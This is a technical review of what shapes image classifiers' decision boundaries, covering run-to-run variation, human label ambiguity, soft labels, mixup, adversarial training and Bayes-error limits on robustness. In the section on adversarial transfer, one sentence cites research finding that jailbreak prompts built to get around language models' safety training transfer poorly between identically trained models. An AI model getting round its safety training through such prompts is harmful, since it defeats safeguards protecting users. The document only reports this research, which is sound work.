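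Very small differences in training can change the other answers. Two runs of a smaller network on CIFAR-10 disagreed on 8.0% of images. Giving them the same starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, and also fixing the order of the images reduced it to zero on CPUs. On GPUs, which do not repeat calculations exactly, the runs still disagreed on 3.7% of images.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) connects this variation to calibration. If 70% of runs label certain images "cat", about 70% of those images are cats. But as with a single model, calibration doesn't show which images are ambiguous. Images on which the runs split evenly might be ambiguous, or they might be clear images that each run has an even chance of getting right. The split seems to be a poor guide to ambiguity, since even networks with different architectures were unanimous on many CIFAR-10H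 images on which people disagreed.

Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, avoided this difficulty by generating data with known label probabilities. Each example had 32 binary features, and the true log odds were a weighted sum of them. They trained pairs of networks, some with a single hidden unit, on the same 67 million examples. The networks in each pair had about the same average loss but still gave different probabilities for the same new example. Snapp and Shamir attribute part of the difference to the problem having several equally good solutions, and more data would not remove that part. They did not measure how often the predicted label changed.

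Shared errors also seem to lie deeper inside the wrong region than errors only one model makes. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how often models kept a wrong answer after the image was altered. In one test, a model kept the same wrong answer 61% of the time if at least three quarters of models from other families had also given it, and 27% of the time if at most a quarter had. In a second test, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison doesn't control for the models' confidence, and some of the shared "errors" may be correct answers to mislabelled images.

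Some shared difficulties involve images that should be easy for people. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) tested 40 ImageNet classifiers that varied widely in accuracy and architecture, and reports that a combination of object and background that was hard for one classifier was also hard for others. A cat in front of a concrete wall was one combination that stood out.

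Error consistency measures how closely the errors of two classifiers match. It is 0 if they fail on the same images only as often as expected by chance, given their accuracies, and 1 if they always fail on the same ones. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike ordinary training data, found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people. The table above implies 0.57 for two runs on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the images differ, but it suggests that networks share errors with one another that they do not share with people.

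The same caution applies to language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement this close suggests they may not have been separate models.

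### How much of the variation is error

Lei and colleagues define decision boundary variability as the probability that two training runs give different answers to an input drawn from the data distribution. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured the same quantity, but Lei and colleagues estimated it with 100,000 artificial images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Variability fell with longer training and more data. Across networks of different widths and depths, it tracked test error closely, with rank correlations above 0.9.

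Part of this relationship is arithmetic. With two classes, whenever two runs disagree, one of them is wrong, so a variability of 10% implies an average error rate of at least 5%. Lei and colleagues prove a slightly stronger bound,

error ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2V)) / 2,

where V is the variability and the error rate is at most 50%. For V = 10% it gives 5.3%. There is no similar bound in the other direction. If every run put the boundary between the bell curves exactly at 0, the variability would be zero and the error rate would still be 15.9%, all of it due to ambiguity. Low variability is therefore compatible with a great deal of ambiguity, and also with errors that every run makes.

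Changing the training examples can move the boundary too. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small networks to classify molecules and materials, repeating the training ten times on random resamples of the same training set. Across nine small datasets, two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but gave different answers to 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples. Averaging several networks trained on the same resample did not consistently reduce this disagreement, but averaging five networks trained on different resamples reduced it by 40% to 54%.

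They also tried to predict which answers would change. On every dataset, one extra retraining predicted these changes better than the entropy of the original model's probabilities did. Evidently, a single model's near-ties only partly indicate where its boundary would move.

A network's output scores can vary between training runs even when its predictions hardly change. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 100 times on two CIFAR-10 classes. They show two runs with similar accuracy and similar predictions, but one run had noticeably more images with a small gap between the two class scores (the output margin). The number of images that count as close to the boundary by this measure therefore depends partly on the run.

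### Between real inputs

Accuracy limits how often two networks can disagree on real images, but not how often they can disagree at points between those images. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) chose 500 random triples of CIFAR-10 training images and compared the classes two networks predicted at 2,500 points in the plane through each triple. The agreement score is the share of points where both networks predict the same class.

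The table compares training runs that differ only in their randomness. SGD is a standard training method, and SAM is an addition to it that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Architecture | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD with SAM | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| VGG | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
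| ViT | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% | 82.2% |

Two ResNet-18 runs disagreed at 16.3% of the points in these planes. They can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, because at least one run must be wrong each time they disagree. The runs therefore agree less often between images than on them, though still far more often than chance. Training with SAM raised agreement between ResNet-18 runs by 3.5 points while accuracy hardly changed, so the training method helps determine the boundary in regions where the data don't settle it.

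The architecture also affects where the boundaries fall. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 and VGG, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had similar decision regions, and the widest ones agreed most from run to run. The other types of network differed from them and from one another. In a plane through three photographs, of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, ViT and MLP-Mixer consistently classified one region as "automobile" when training was repeated, but the convolutional networks had no such region. This region can hardly mark an ambiguity between the things in the photographs. It looks like a bias shared by networks of a certain type.

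ResNet-18 and ViT had accuracies of 95.3% and 75.5%, so they must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images. Somepalli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two classify test images similarly but draw very different boundaries. Some of the difference between the models' boundaries may come from ViT being less accurate. MLP-Mixer is a better example of an effect of architecture, because it was more accurate than ViT but its boundaries were less reproducible.

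Width matters most when some labels are wrong. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels, the same ones in every run, and varied the width of a ResNet-18. Networks just wide enough to fit most of the labels had boundaries broken into many small pieces, which changed from run to run. Much wider networks had smooth boundaries that were reproducible again, and the mislabelled images sat well inside regions of the wrong class. A boundary that is reproducible across runs may therefore contain errors learned from the shared training labels.

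These planes contain few plausible photographs. Most points within the triangle formed by the three images look like overlays, and at least half of the grid lies outside the triangle, since a triangle fills at most half of any rectangle around it. High agreement on these planes shows that networks extend what they have learned in similar ways, but it is weak evidence of how they treat ambiguous images.

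### Far from the data

Somepalli and colleagues also drew planes through images of random pixels and through photographs with their pixels shuffled. Each network assigned nearly every point on these planes to the same class, but the class differed between networks. A DenseNet classified all the random images as "bird", while ViT classified them as "frog" or "automobile". Somepalli and colleagues prove that a network whose output varies smoothly enough must be nearly constant over most of the space of possible images.

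The boundary is sparse among noise images, and different architectures disagree on how to classify them. This is expected where neither the labels nor any pattern in the data constrains the answer. The evidence consists of pictures of a few networks' decision regions, without agreement scores, so it does not show how much repeated runs of one architecture would differ.

### Adversarial examples that fool other networks

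Adversarial examples lie close to real images but usually outside the support of the data. Paiton and colleagues found that the curvature of the boundary near such examples was consistent across random starting weights and architectures, and their control experiments gave consistent results for distance too. However, two boundaries can have the same curvature and the same distance from an input and still lie in different places. For example, the two tilted lines, with weights of 10 and −10, both have zero curvature and are equally far from (1, 0), but in opposite directions.

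The distance may not always be so stable either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, the share of inputs for which software can prove that no small change alters the answer. It reports a gap of 83 percentage points between the highest and lowest of ten training runs of the same network. A proof can fail even when the boundary is far away, so the gap is not entirely due to differences in distance.

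A more direct test is to alter an image until one network misclassifies it, then check whether another network misclassifies it too. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) does this with 5,000 images for each pair of models, in both directions, and measures the models' similarity by how often the second network also misclassifies the altered images.

The views differ on whether an adversarial example for one model should also fool another. An adversarial example for the first tilted line, such as (1, −0.15), does not fool the second, because the direction of the tilt was an accident. In the task with a hundred faint features, any network that learns from enough data will use those features, so shifting all of them against the label will fool every such network. Adversarial examples often do carry over between models, which counts against a purely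 accidental tilt, and the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues support the explanation that the networks share predictive patterns.

However, an adversarial example can carry over from one network to another even if their boundaries differ. In the faint-feature task, for an input whose visible feature is plus, the best rule switches its answer when the faint features sum to about −5.5, while a rule that ignores the visible feature switches at 0. An attack that moves the sum from 20 to −20 fools both rules, although they give different answers when the sum is between −5.5 and 0.

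Many adversarial examples also fail to transfer between models, including those that Nakkiran designed not to transfer and many of the small changes that Crawford and colleagues tested. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar lack of agreement between models for prompts designed to get around their safety training.

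## Whether training can move the boundary onto ambiguous inputs

Where the training data don't determine the boundary's position, the training procedure does, so a different procedure should be able to move it. Ideally, the network's top two scores would tie on a digit that people read as either a 3 or a 5, but not on an altered 3 that everyone still reads as a 3.

A change in training can also make a network less confident without moving its boundary, as halving all its class scores would. Lower confidence on ambiguous images is therefore weak evidence that the boundary has moved. A change in the network's answers to those images is better evidence. The best test is to search for boundary points again after the change in training and show them to people.

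### Soft labels

Suppose 60% of people call a blurry photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog. Ordinary training uses the hard label "cat", while soft-label training uses the 60/40 split. The table shows the cross-entropy loss for several possible network outputs for "cat", with the remaining probability on "dog".

| Probability of "cat" | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
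| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of "cat" approaches 100%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two scores. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at 60%, where the score for "cat" is only 0.41 higher. If the votes were evenly split, the loss would be lowest when the two scores were equal.

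Soft labels can also correct the position of the boundary, because the vote shares indicate how far away it is. In the bell-curve example, a classifier trained only on the majority labels of two inputs, at −1.5 and 0.4, might put its boundary midway between them, at −0.55, where class 1 has a true probability of 75%. The true log odds of class 2 at the two inputs are −3 and 0.8, and a straight line through these values crosses zero at 0, where the two classes are equally likely. Real votes are less precise than these true values. Six voters would all agree about the input at −1.5 three times out of four, and a unanimous vote doesn't show how far away the boundary is.

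In 2019, Peterson and colleagues, who collected the CIFAR-10H votes, found that fine-tuning pretrained networks on the vote shares improved generalisation. But collecting several votes per image also corrects wrong labels, which could raise accuracy even if training used only the majority answer. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the effect of training on vote shares from the effect of correcting labels in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They collected about six judgments for each of 5,530 images, some from MNIST and some from Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of blended digits made with a generative model. For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, so one person could accept both a 1 and a 7.

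They trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the soft labels. The table gives the results for the most accurate network on test images that people disagreed about. Accuracy means agreement with the new majority label, and divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human soft labels.

| | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain from new majority labels | −0.2 points | +4.4 points |
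| Further gain from soft labels | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Divergence after training on majority labels | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Divergence after training on soft labels | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The most popular class in a soft label is the same as the majority label, so relabelling does not explain the further gain in accuracy. The network must have changed some of its answers, so its boundary moved. Accuracy also rose by 1.6 and 4.0 points on images that people agreed about, which shows that the benefit was not specific to ambiguous digits. The networks trained on soft labels also varied less in their confidence between training runs.

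The evidence that the boundary moves is weaker for photographs. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* compares soft and hard labels on 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement. Soft labels reduced the divergence between the classifier's predictions and the annotators' votes from 0.60 to 0.41, but accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 78.5% for hard labels, a difference well within the variation between runs. Some answers may still have changed, with gains and losses cancelling out. The experiment trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network, so it could not change how strongly the earlier layers amplify small changes to the pixels. On the sentence pairs of ChaosNLI, the same method raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%, so the boundary clearly did move there.

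Mendes and colleagues also found a modest effect on photographs. Soft labels raised the correlation between the network's entropy and people's from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H.

Collecting the votes would take the most work. At the CIFAR-10H rate of about 51 votes per image, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need 2.6 million. Pavlovic and colleagues' rate of six per image would reduce this to 300,000. The votes would still cover only ordinary images, so training on them would not directly constrain the boundary near a finely altered 3.

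### Fine-tuning on answers to boundary images

One remedy is to train the networks on people's answers about the boundary points. Wei and colleagues trained their networks further on generated digits labelled with people's answers, mixed with an equal share of ordinary MNIST digits. The rank correlation between the VGG network's entropy and the entropy of people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Across the networks, accuracy in predicting people's answers to the generated digits rose by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed, except for the logistic regression model, which got worse.

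The test images were very similar to the training images. Wei and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, so both sets came from the same generator, guided by the same original networks. They also don't say whether they divided the data by image or by individual answer. If they divided it by answer, the networks had already trained on many of the test images, with other people's answers as labels.

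The higher accuracy shows that the boundary moved past some of these images. But many of them had been near-ties for one of the networks, so a small shift was enough to change its answer. The new boundary could still run through other clear digits that the original search did not target. The same doubt applies to the mixed training with AmbiGuess images, because Weiss and colleagues also tested it on images from the same generator.

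Wei and colleagues came closer to a proper test in a second round. They fine-tuned a separate network for each of 18 people. For each of 18 pairs of people, they then generated about 180 new images that the two people's networks should classify as different digits. The two people split between the intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than on the earlier images. When they did split, they did so in the predicted direction 12 points more often.

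The second round is still an imperfect test because only two people viewed each image, but it suggests that fine-tuning did much less to make new boundary images ambiguous than the rise from 0.08 to 0.74 implies.

### Learning what images look like

The usual classification loss depends only on the probabilities of the classes, not on whether an image looks real. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, added a second objective that does depend on this. Adding the same constant to all of a network's scores leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged. A joint energy-based model uses this freedom to make the scores also measure how plausible an image is, through

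log Σ_i exp(z_i).

Training raises this quantity for real images and lowers it for images that the network generates by a random walk towards higher plausibility. A weight α sets the balance between ordinary classification (α = 0) and modelling images without labels (α = 1).

Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 11 values of α, the probabilities matched the CIFAR-10H votes most closely at α = 0.8, although none of the networks had been trained on human votes. Ordinary classifiers gave too little probability to the less popular answers, while purely generative networks separated the classes poorly.

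The match with people's answers doesn't show that the boundary moved. It was measured by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a network for giving almost no probability to an answer that some people chose. A network can do better on this measure just by being less confident. A fair comparison would need an ordinary network with its scores divided by a well-chosen constant.

Another of their tests gives better evidence. It used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for which people choose the shape about 96% of the time. As α increased, networks trained on ImageNet chose the shape more often, reaching nearly 70%. The hybrid objective thus brought the networks' answers closer to people's on images that most people find clear. No one has shown that the new boundary runs through images that people find ambiguous.

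The method also takes a lot of compute and is unstable. Each training step includes 20 steps of the random walk, and runs took up to 36 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and up to five days for ImageNet. The best α ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the measure of human likeness.

### Blending images and labels

Mixup creates soft labels without asking anyone. It takes two training images x_a and x_b with labels y_a and y_b, picks a weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on the blend

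x = λx_a + (1 − λ)x_b, y = λy_a + (1 − λ)y_b.

If mixup's blending weight λ is 0.6, a cat overlaid with a fainter ship gets the label 60% cat and 40% ship. An even blend gets a tied label, so mixup directly pulls the boundary towards the midpoints between images of different classes.

But mixup's formula assigns this tie whether or not the blended input is ambiguous. In the bell-curve example, an even blend of a class 1 input at −1 and a class 2 input at 3 falls at 1. Mixup labels it 50:50, although the true probability of class 2 there is 88%. Over many pairs, these errors cancel at 0 because the example is symmetric, so the boundary stays in the right place while the probabilities around it move closer to 50%. Real classes have no such symmetry to keep the boundary in place.

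People may not see a blend of two images as ambiguous either. They may recognise both objects, or only the one with the stronger outlines. Pavlovic and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people do not label blends according to the mixing ratio. In their own study of Ambiguous-MNIST, whose original labels came from a classifier, human votes changed the most popular label for about a third of the images. Their most accurate network, when trained on the original labels, agreed with those labels on 88% of the disputed test images but with the human majority on only 56%. A network trained on artificial labels can therefore learn a consistent form of ambiguity that people do not share.

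### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the network to keep giving the original label when an image is altered within a set limit. It therefore affects the part of the boundary that annotators' votes on ordinary images do not.

In the tilted-line example, an attacker can change the second coordinate, so the arbitrary weight on that coordinate now causes errors, and training reduces the weight. Removing this artefact does not reduce accuracy on real inputs.

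Removing faint features can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the task with one visible feature and 100 faint ones, if the attacker can shift each faint feature by 0.4, the best response is to use only the visible feature, and accuracy falls from 98.8% to 90%. If the limit were 0.1, the sum of the faint features would still match the label 84% of the time after the attack, so it would still be useful for classification.

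Once the network relies on the visible feature alone, an input can reach the boundary only if that feature changes, and a person would notice the change. The boundary has therefore moved towards inputs that are ambiguous to people. It has also moved away from true ties, because the faint features may still make the label almost certain at the boundary, as they did when a smudge hid the visible feature.

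Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why the changes look the way they do. If a network's scores respond less to changes that leave the data support than to changes along it, the direction in which the scores change fastest lies roughly along the support, so following it alters an image in ways that resemble real variation. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows a related effect in a two-dimensional example that includes a region where the data don't determine the boundary. Adversarial training produced a shorter and simpler boundary than ordinary training did.

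Addepalli and colleagues found that large changes to photographs, when computed with adversarially trained networks, tend to make the images look like another class. In one example, changing each colour value by at most 16/255 made a frog look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training would still teach the network to label this image "frog", which can push the boundary past the point where people start to see a deer. For one standard method, raising the limit in training from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81% to 65%. The same increase reduced accuracy by between 5 and 9 percentage points for three other methods.

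Addepalli and colleagues' method relaxes this demand. For some of the larger changes, the target is a weighted average of the network's probabilities for the original image and for a more strongly altered version. The half-deer gets a soft label, so the boundary can pass near it. But the label comes from the network's predictions rather than from people, so the method can place the boundary on ambiguous images only to the extent that those predictions match human judgments.

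Paiton and colleagues found more varied wrong classes near most images after adversarial training. This seems to count against the boundary having moved onto ambiguous images, because in that case one might expect a cat to be surrounded mainly by similar animals. However, they measured the entropy of the nearby classes, which shows how evenly spread the classes are but not how similar they are to the original. The boundary was also farther away, and a larger neighbourhood may contain more classes. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that the changes look more meaningful, but it shows that a visible change towards another class need not lead to a class that people would confuse with the original.

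### What moves and what only softens

Adversarial training has the clearest effect on the boundary itself. It moves the boundary several times farther from ordinary photographs, which lowering the network's confidence could not do. It also removes some of the boundary points that look just like clear images, but the network can still score two classes equally on an image that people recognise easily.

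Soft labels from people mainly make classifiers less confident on photographs, but they also improve accuracy on digits and sentence pairs, which shows that they can move the boundary. The hybrid objective brings some answers closer to people's, though its close match to the CIFAR-10H votes could come largely from lower confidence. Mixup changes both the boundary and the confidence around it, but neither is guaranteed to match human judgment. Fine-tuning on boundary images moves the boundary where people have labeled images, but new searches may find clear images on the boundary elsewhere.

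A natural next experiment would be to search for boundary points of an adversarially trained network, train the network on people's answers to them, and repeat the search on the retrained network. If the boundary is moving onto ambiguous inputs, people should disagree about a larger share of the boundary points in each round, including points found by a search that wasn't used in the training.

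## What ambiguity near the boundary means for robustness

Adversarial training and robustness tests both assume that a small enough change to an image leaves its correct label unchanged. In a typical test, an attacker alters each image within a fixed limit, and any output other than the original label counts as an error. This is reasonable for a clearly written 3. But a slight change may turn a digit that is barely a 3 into a 5, and a network that then labels it a 5 may be correct.

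Suppose an attacker can move every input from the two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, by up to 0.5. With the boundary at 0, a class 2 input is safe only if it starts above 0.5, and 30.9% of class 2 inputs start below that. Class 1 is the mirror image, so the error rate rises from 15.9% to 30.9%.

Pydi and Jog (2019) prove in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that no classifier can do better. Their proof pairs class 1 inputs with class 2 inputs. If two paired inputs are at most 1 apart, the attacker can move both to the same point, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. When the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the largest share of inputs that can be paired this way. That share is 61.7% here. Once the attacker can move inputs by 1, every input can be paired, so the lowest possible error rate is 50%, which a classifier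 can achieve by always giving the same answer.

The extra 15 percentage points come from inputs that start on the correct side of the boundary but within 0.5 of it. For example, the attacker can move a class 2 input from 0.3 to −0.2. Of the unaltered inputs at −0.2, 60% belong to class 1, so "class 1" is the best answer for anyone who does not know about the attack. If the correct answer were defined as the most probable class at the new position, the Bayes-optimal classifier would make no errors.

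The right standard depends on what the label means. If it records what the writer meant, a bank that reads a tampered 3 on a cheque as a 5 has made a mistake, and the 30.9% is a real, unavoidable error rate. If it describes what the image shows, tampering can change the correct label, and some of the recorded errors are correct answers.

### The best boundary under attack

An attacker can also change where the boundary should be. Suppose class 2 lies to the right of a boundary at a, and the attacker can move inputs by ε. The attacker then defeats class 2 inputs up to a + ε and class 1 inputs down to a − ε. Moving the boundary slightly to the right loses some class 2 inputs near a + ε and saves some class 1 inputs near a − ε. At the best boundary the two effects balance:

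p_2(a + ε) = p_1(a − ε),

where p_1 and p_2 are the heights of the two curves, each multiplied by how common its class is. With ε = 0, this is the condition for a true tie.

In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) uses this condition to find the best boundaries for several one-dimensional tasks. For two equal bell curves, the ordinary boundary remains the best if the attacker can move inputs by at most half the distance between the means, so robustness doesn't reduce accuracy in that range. The table applies Frank's results to that task and two variations, with an attacker who can move inputs by 0.5.

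| Task | Ordinary boundary | Best boundary under attack | Probability of the likelier class there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal curves | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Same curves, class 1 twice as common | 0.35 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Both curves centred on 0, standard deviations 1 and 2 | ±1.36 | ±2.35 | 80% |

In the second task, moving the boundary from 0.35 to 0.69 lowers the error rate under attack from 27.9% to 27.0% but raises it on unaltered inputs from 14.5% to 15.7%. In the third, the best classifier under attack reduces errors on the tightly packed narrow class but increases them on the thinly spread wide one. Its boundary runs through inputs that are 80% likely to belong to the wide class, so they are unambiguous under either of the earlier cut-offs.

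Such a large shift seems unusual. In Frank's other examples, the two boundaries are never farther apart than the attacker can move an input. Frank proves that this always holds for some kinds of one-dimensional task, including those in which every label is certain and the inputs fill an interval. Less is known about higher dimensions.

Requiring robustness can also leave more than one best position for the boundary. In another of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probability of class 2 jumps from 25% to 75% at 0. Without an attacker, the only optimal boundary is at 0. Against an attacker who can move inputs by ε, for any ε up to a third, every boundary between −ε and ε is optimal. A network trained to resist attacks can therefore have its boundary on clear inputs and still perform its task as well as possible.

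### Attacked photographs that people misread

Nobody knows the class probabilities for photographs, but people can say what they see in one after an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to do this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The researchers adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10 images and many more synthetic ones, then attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Each colour value could change by up to 8/255. The network correctly classified 93.68% of the 10,000 unaltered test images and 73.71% of the attacked ones, a record in 2024. It got 2,629 attacked images wrong.

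Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these 2,629 images and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. On average, the three people gave the original label about 64% of the time, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 gave the original label 44% of the time.

The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, and some of their examples clearly show a different class, so an invalid image can still belong to one of the classes. The other invalid images showed no clear object, so they may be ambiguous or may belong to no class.

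Changed labels therefore account for about 28% of the network's recorded errors. Raters could still recognise the original class in the other 1,902 images, so most of the errors were real. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score only from 73.71% to 79.49%. However, the rule for deciding which images are valid is rough. An image that two raters call a horse and two call a dog counts as valid, although it may well be ambiguous, and lucky guesses also count as recognition.

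The paper also estimates that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. The raters did not classify the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and the researchers assumed that people would get all of them right. If people missed 2% of these, the estimate would fall to 89%. The attack did not cause all of the estimated 10% error, since people also misread some of the unaltered images. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the estimate does not show how well people would classify images altered to fool them.

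The estimate does agree with a separate prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and only E is left, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack. But reaching human-level accuracy would take about 10^30 calculations by this formula, up to a billion times as many as the researchers used for their best network. An extrapolation that long is weak evidence for an exact limit.

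### Limits calculated from the Bayes error

One can also try to calculate such a limit from how much the classes overlap. Zhang and Sun (2024) do this in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs with a correct answer that provably survives every change within the limit. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of each class by placing a small bump of probability on every sample image and adding up the bumps. This is kernel density estimation.
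2. Smooth each distribution over the range of the attack, so that an image's label spreads to everything an attacker could turn that image into.
3. Find where the most probable class changes under the smoothed distributions, and count every input that an attacker could move across this boundary as a failure.
4. For the remaining inputs, add the probability that the label is not the most probable one.

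Subtracting the total from 100% gives the limit on certified accuracy, which is 67.49% for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. The best certified accuracy in 2023 was 62.84%. Zhang and Sun take this as a sign that ambiguity in the data has limited progress.

However, the formula does not give a strict limit. For the two bell curves and changes of up to 0.5, it puts the lowest possible error rate at 31.6%, but a boundary at 0 achieves 30.9%. The figures differ because the third and fourth steps take the frequency of each input from the smoothed distribution, as if the inputs had already shifted at random before the attack.

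The discrepancy for CIFAR-10 looks much larger. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored 73.71% against changes of up to 8/255, although the calculated limit is 67.49% for changes only a quarter that size. Attacks can miss errors, so the network's true robust accuracy may be somewhat lower than its score, but AutoAttack would have had to miss a great many to explain the discrepancy. The first step of the calculation is a more likely explanation, because a few thousand images per class give very little information about a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the estimated overlap depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

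Zhang and Sun also give a stricter version, in which an input counts as robust only if every input within the attacker's range has a completely certain label. No input between the bell curves has such a label, so robust accuracy there is zero under this version. It has the same flaw as the definition under which an input is ambiguous whenever two classes have a probability above zero. On one of the paper's artificial datasets, two interlocking crescents, switching to the stricter definition reduced a network's certified accuracy from 84.24% to practically zero.

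In a companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) study a weaker requirement. An input passes if a random change within the limit alters the answer with probability at most κ. In one dimension, with κ at 10% and changes of up to 0.5, an input passes if it is at least 0.4 from the boundary, because at most a tenth of the possible changes then cross it. The weaker requirement lowers the minimum error for the two bell curves from 30.9% to 27.4%.

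In n dimensions, if the attack limits the change to each coordinate to ε, Zhang and Sun show that the best classifier for this weaker requirement also withstands every change of up to

ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

around each input where its answer is stable enough to pass. With κ = 10%, this is 0.8ε in one dimension but only about ε/1,900 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. So little protection costs almost nothing in accuracy, and for the image datasets in the paper the limit is more than 27 percentage points above the one for certified accuracy. The requirement suits a system that has to cope with random noise. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for the one change in ten that works. Calculating its limit also requires the true class probabilities, which for photographs are again estimates.

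### Whether real classes are far enough apart

Another response to these limits is that real image classes hardly overlap. Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that images of different classes in standard datasets are farther apart than the usual attacks can move them. If any two images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image withstands every change of up to ε. Accuracy and robustness would then be compatible in principle, and flaws in actual networks or their training would explain why they don't achieve both.

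Results from Pydi and Jog's pairing method support the claim about distances. In their samples from two CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve stayed at zero even when each colour value could change by up to 40/255, five times the usual limit.

Distances between sampled images are weak evidence about ambiguity. Suppose someone makes images by choosing all 3,072 colour values at random and labels each image by tossing a coin. Every image would be perfectly ambiguous. In a sample of any realistic size, any two images would still differ greatly in at least one colour value, so the classes would look well separated. A classifier that gives each new image the label of the nearest stored image would be robust around the stored images but would get half of all new images wrong.

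Pydi and Jog replaced each sampled CIFAR-10 image with a bell curve centred on it, to allow for images that the sample missed. When the standard deviation was half the mean distance between images of the two classes, and images could be changed by a length of up to 3, the lowest possible error rate rose from zero to at least 25%. The result depends on how far one spreads the probability around each image, since enough spread makes otherwise separate classes overlap.

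The two positions can be reconciled because Yang and colleagues describe the images in the datasets, while the Bayes-error limits depend on what lies between those images, which nobody has measured. Ordinary accuracy gives some indication of how much the classes overlap. Frank cites a network that classifies more than 99% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the Bayes error must be about 1% or less. Zhang and Sun's estimates for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST range from 3.1% to 5.2%. For CIFAR-10, at least, they seem to have overestimated the overlap, and the claim that classes are separated is closer to the truth for images that actually occur.

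Even when classes are separated, a small change to an image can change its label. The nearest photograph of a dog may be far from a given photograph of a horse, but a much closer image that isn't a real photograph can still look like a dog to people. Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images differed from their originals by at most 8/255 in every colour value, far less than the distance between classes that Pydi and Jog found in their samples. A classifier that kept the original labels for all of these images would pass the robustness test, but most people would label the images differently.

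### When the label changes but the answer does not

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that networks can be too robust in this way. They looked for small changes to MNIST digits that alter the label people give but not the network's answer. Their program searched the training set for the nearest digit of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

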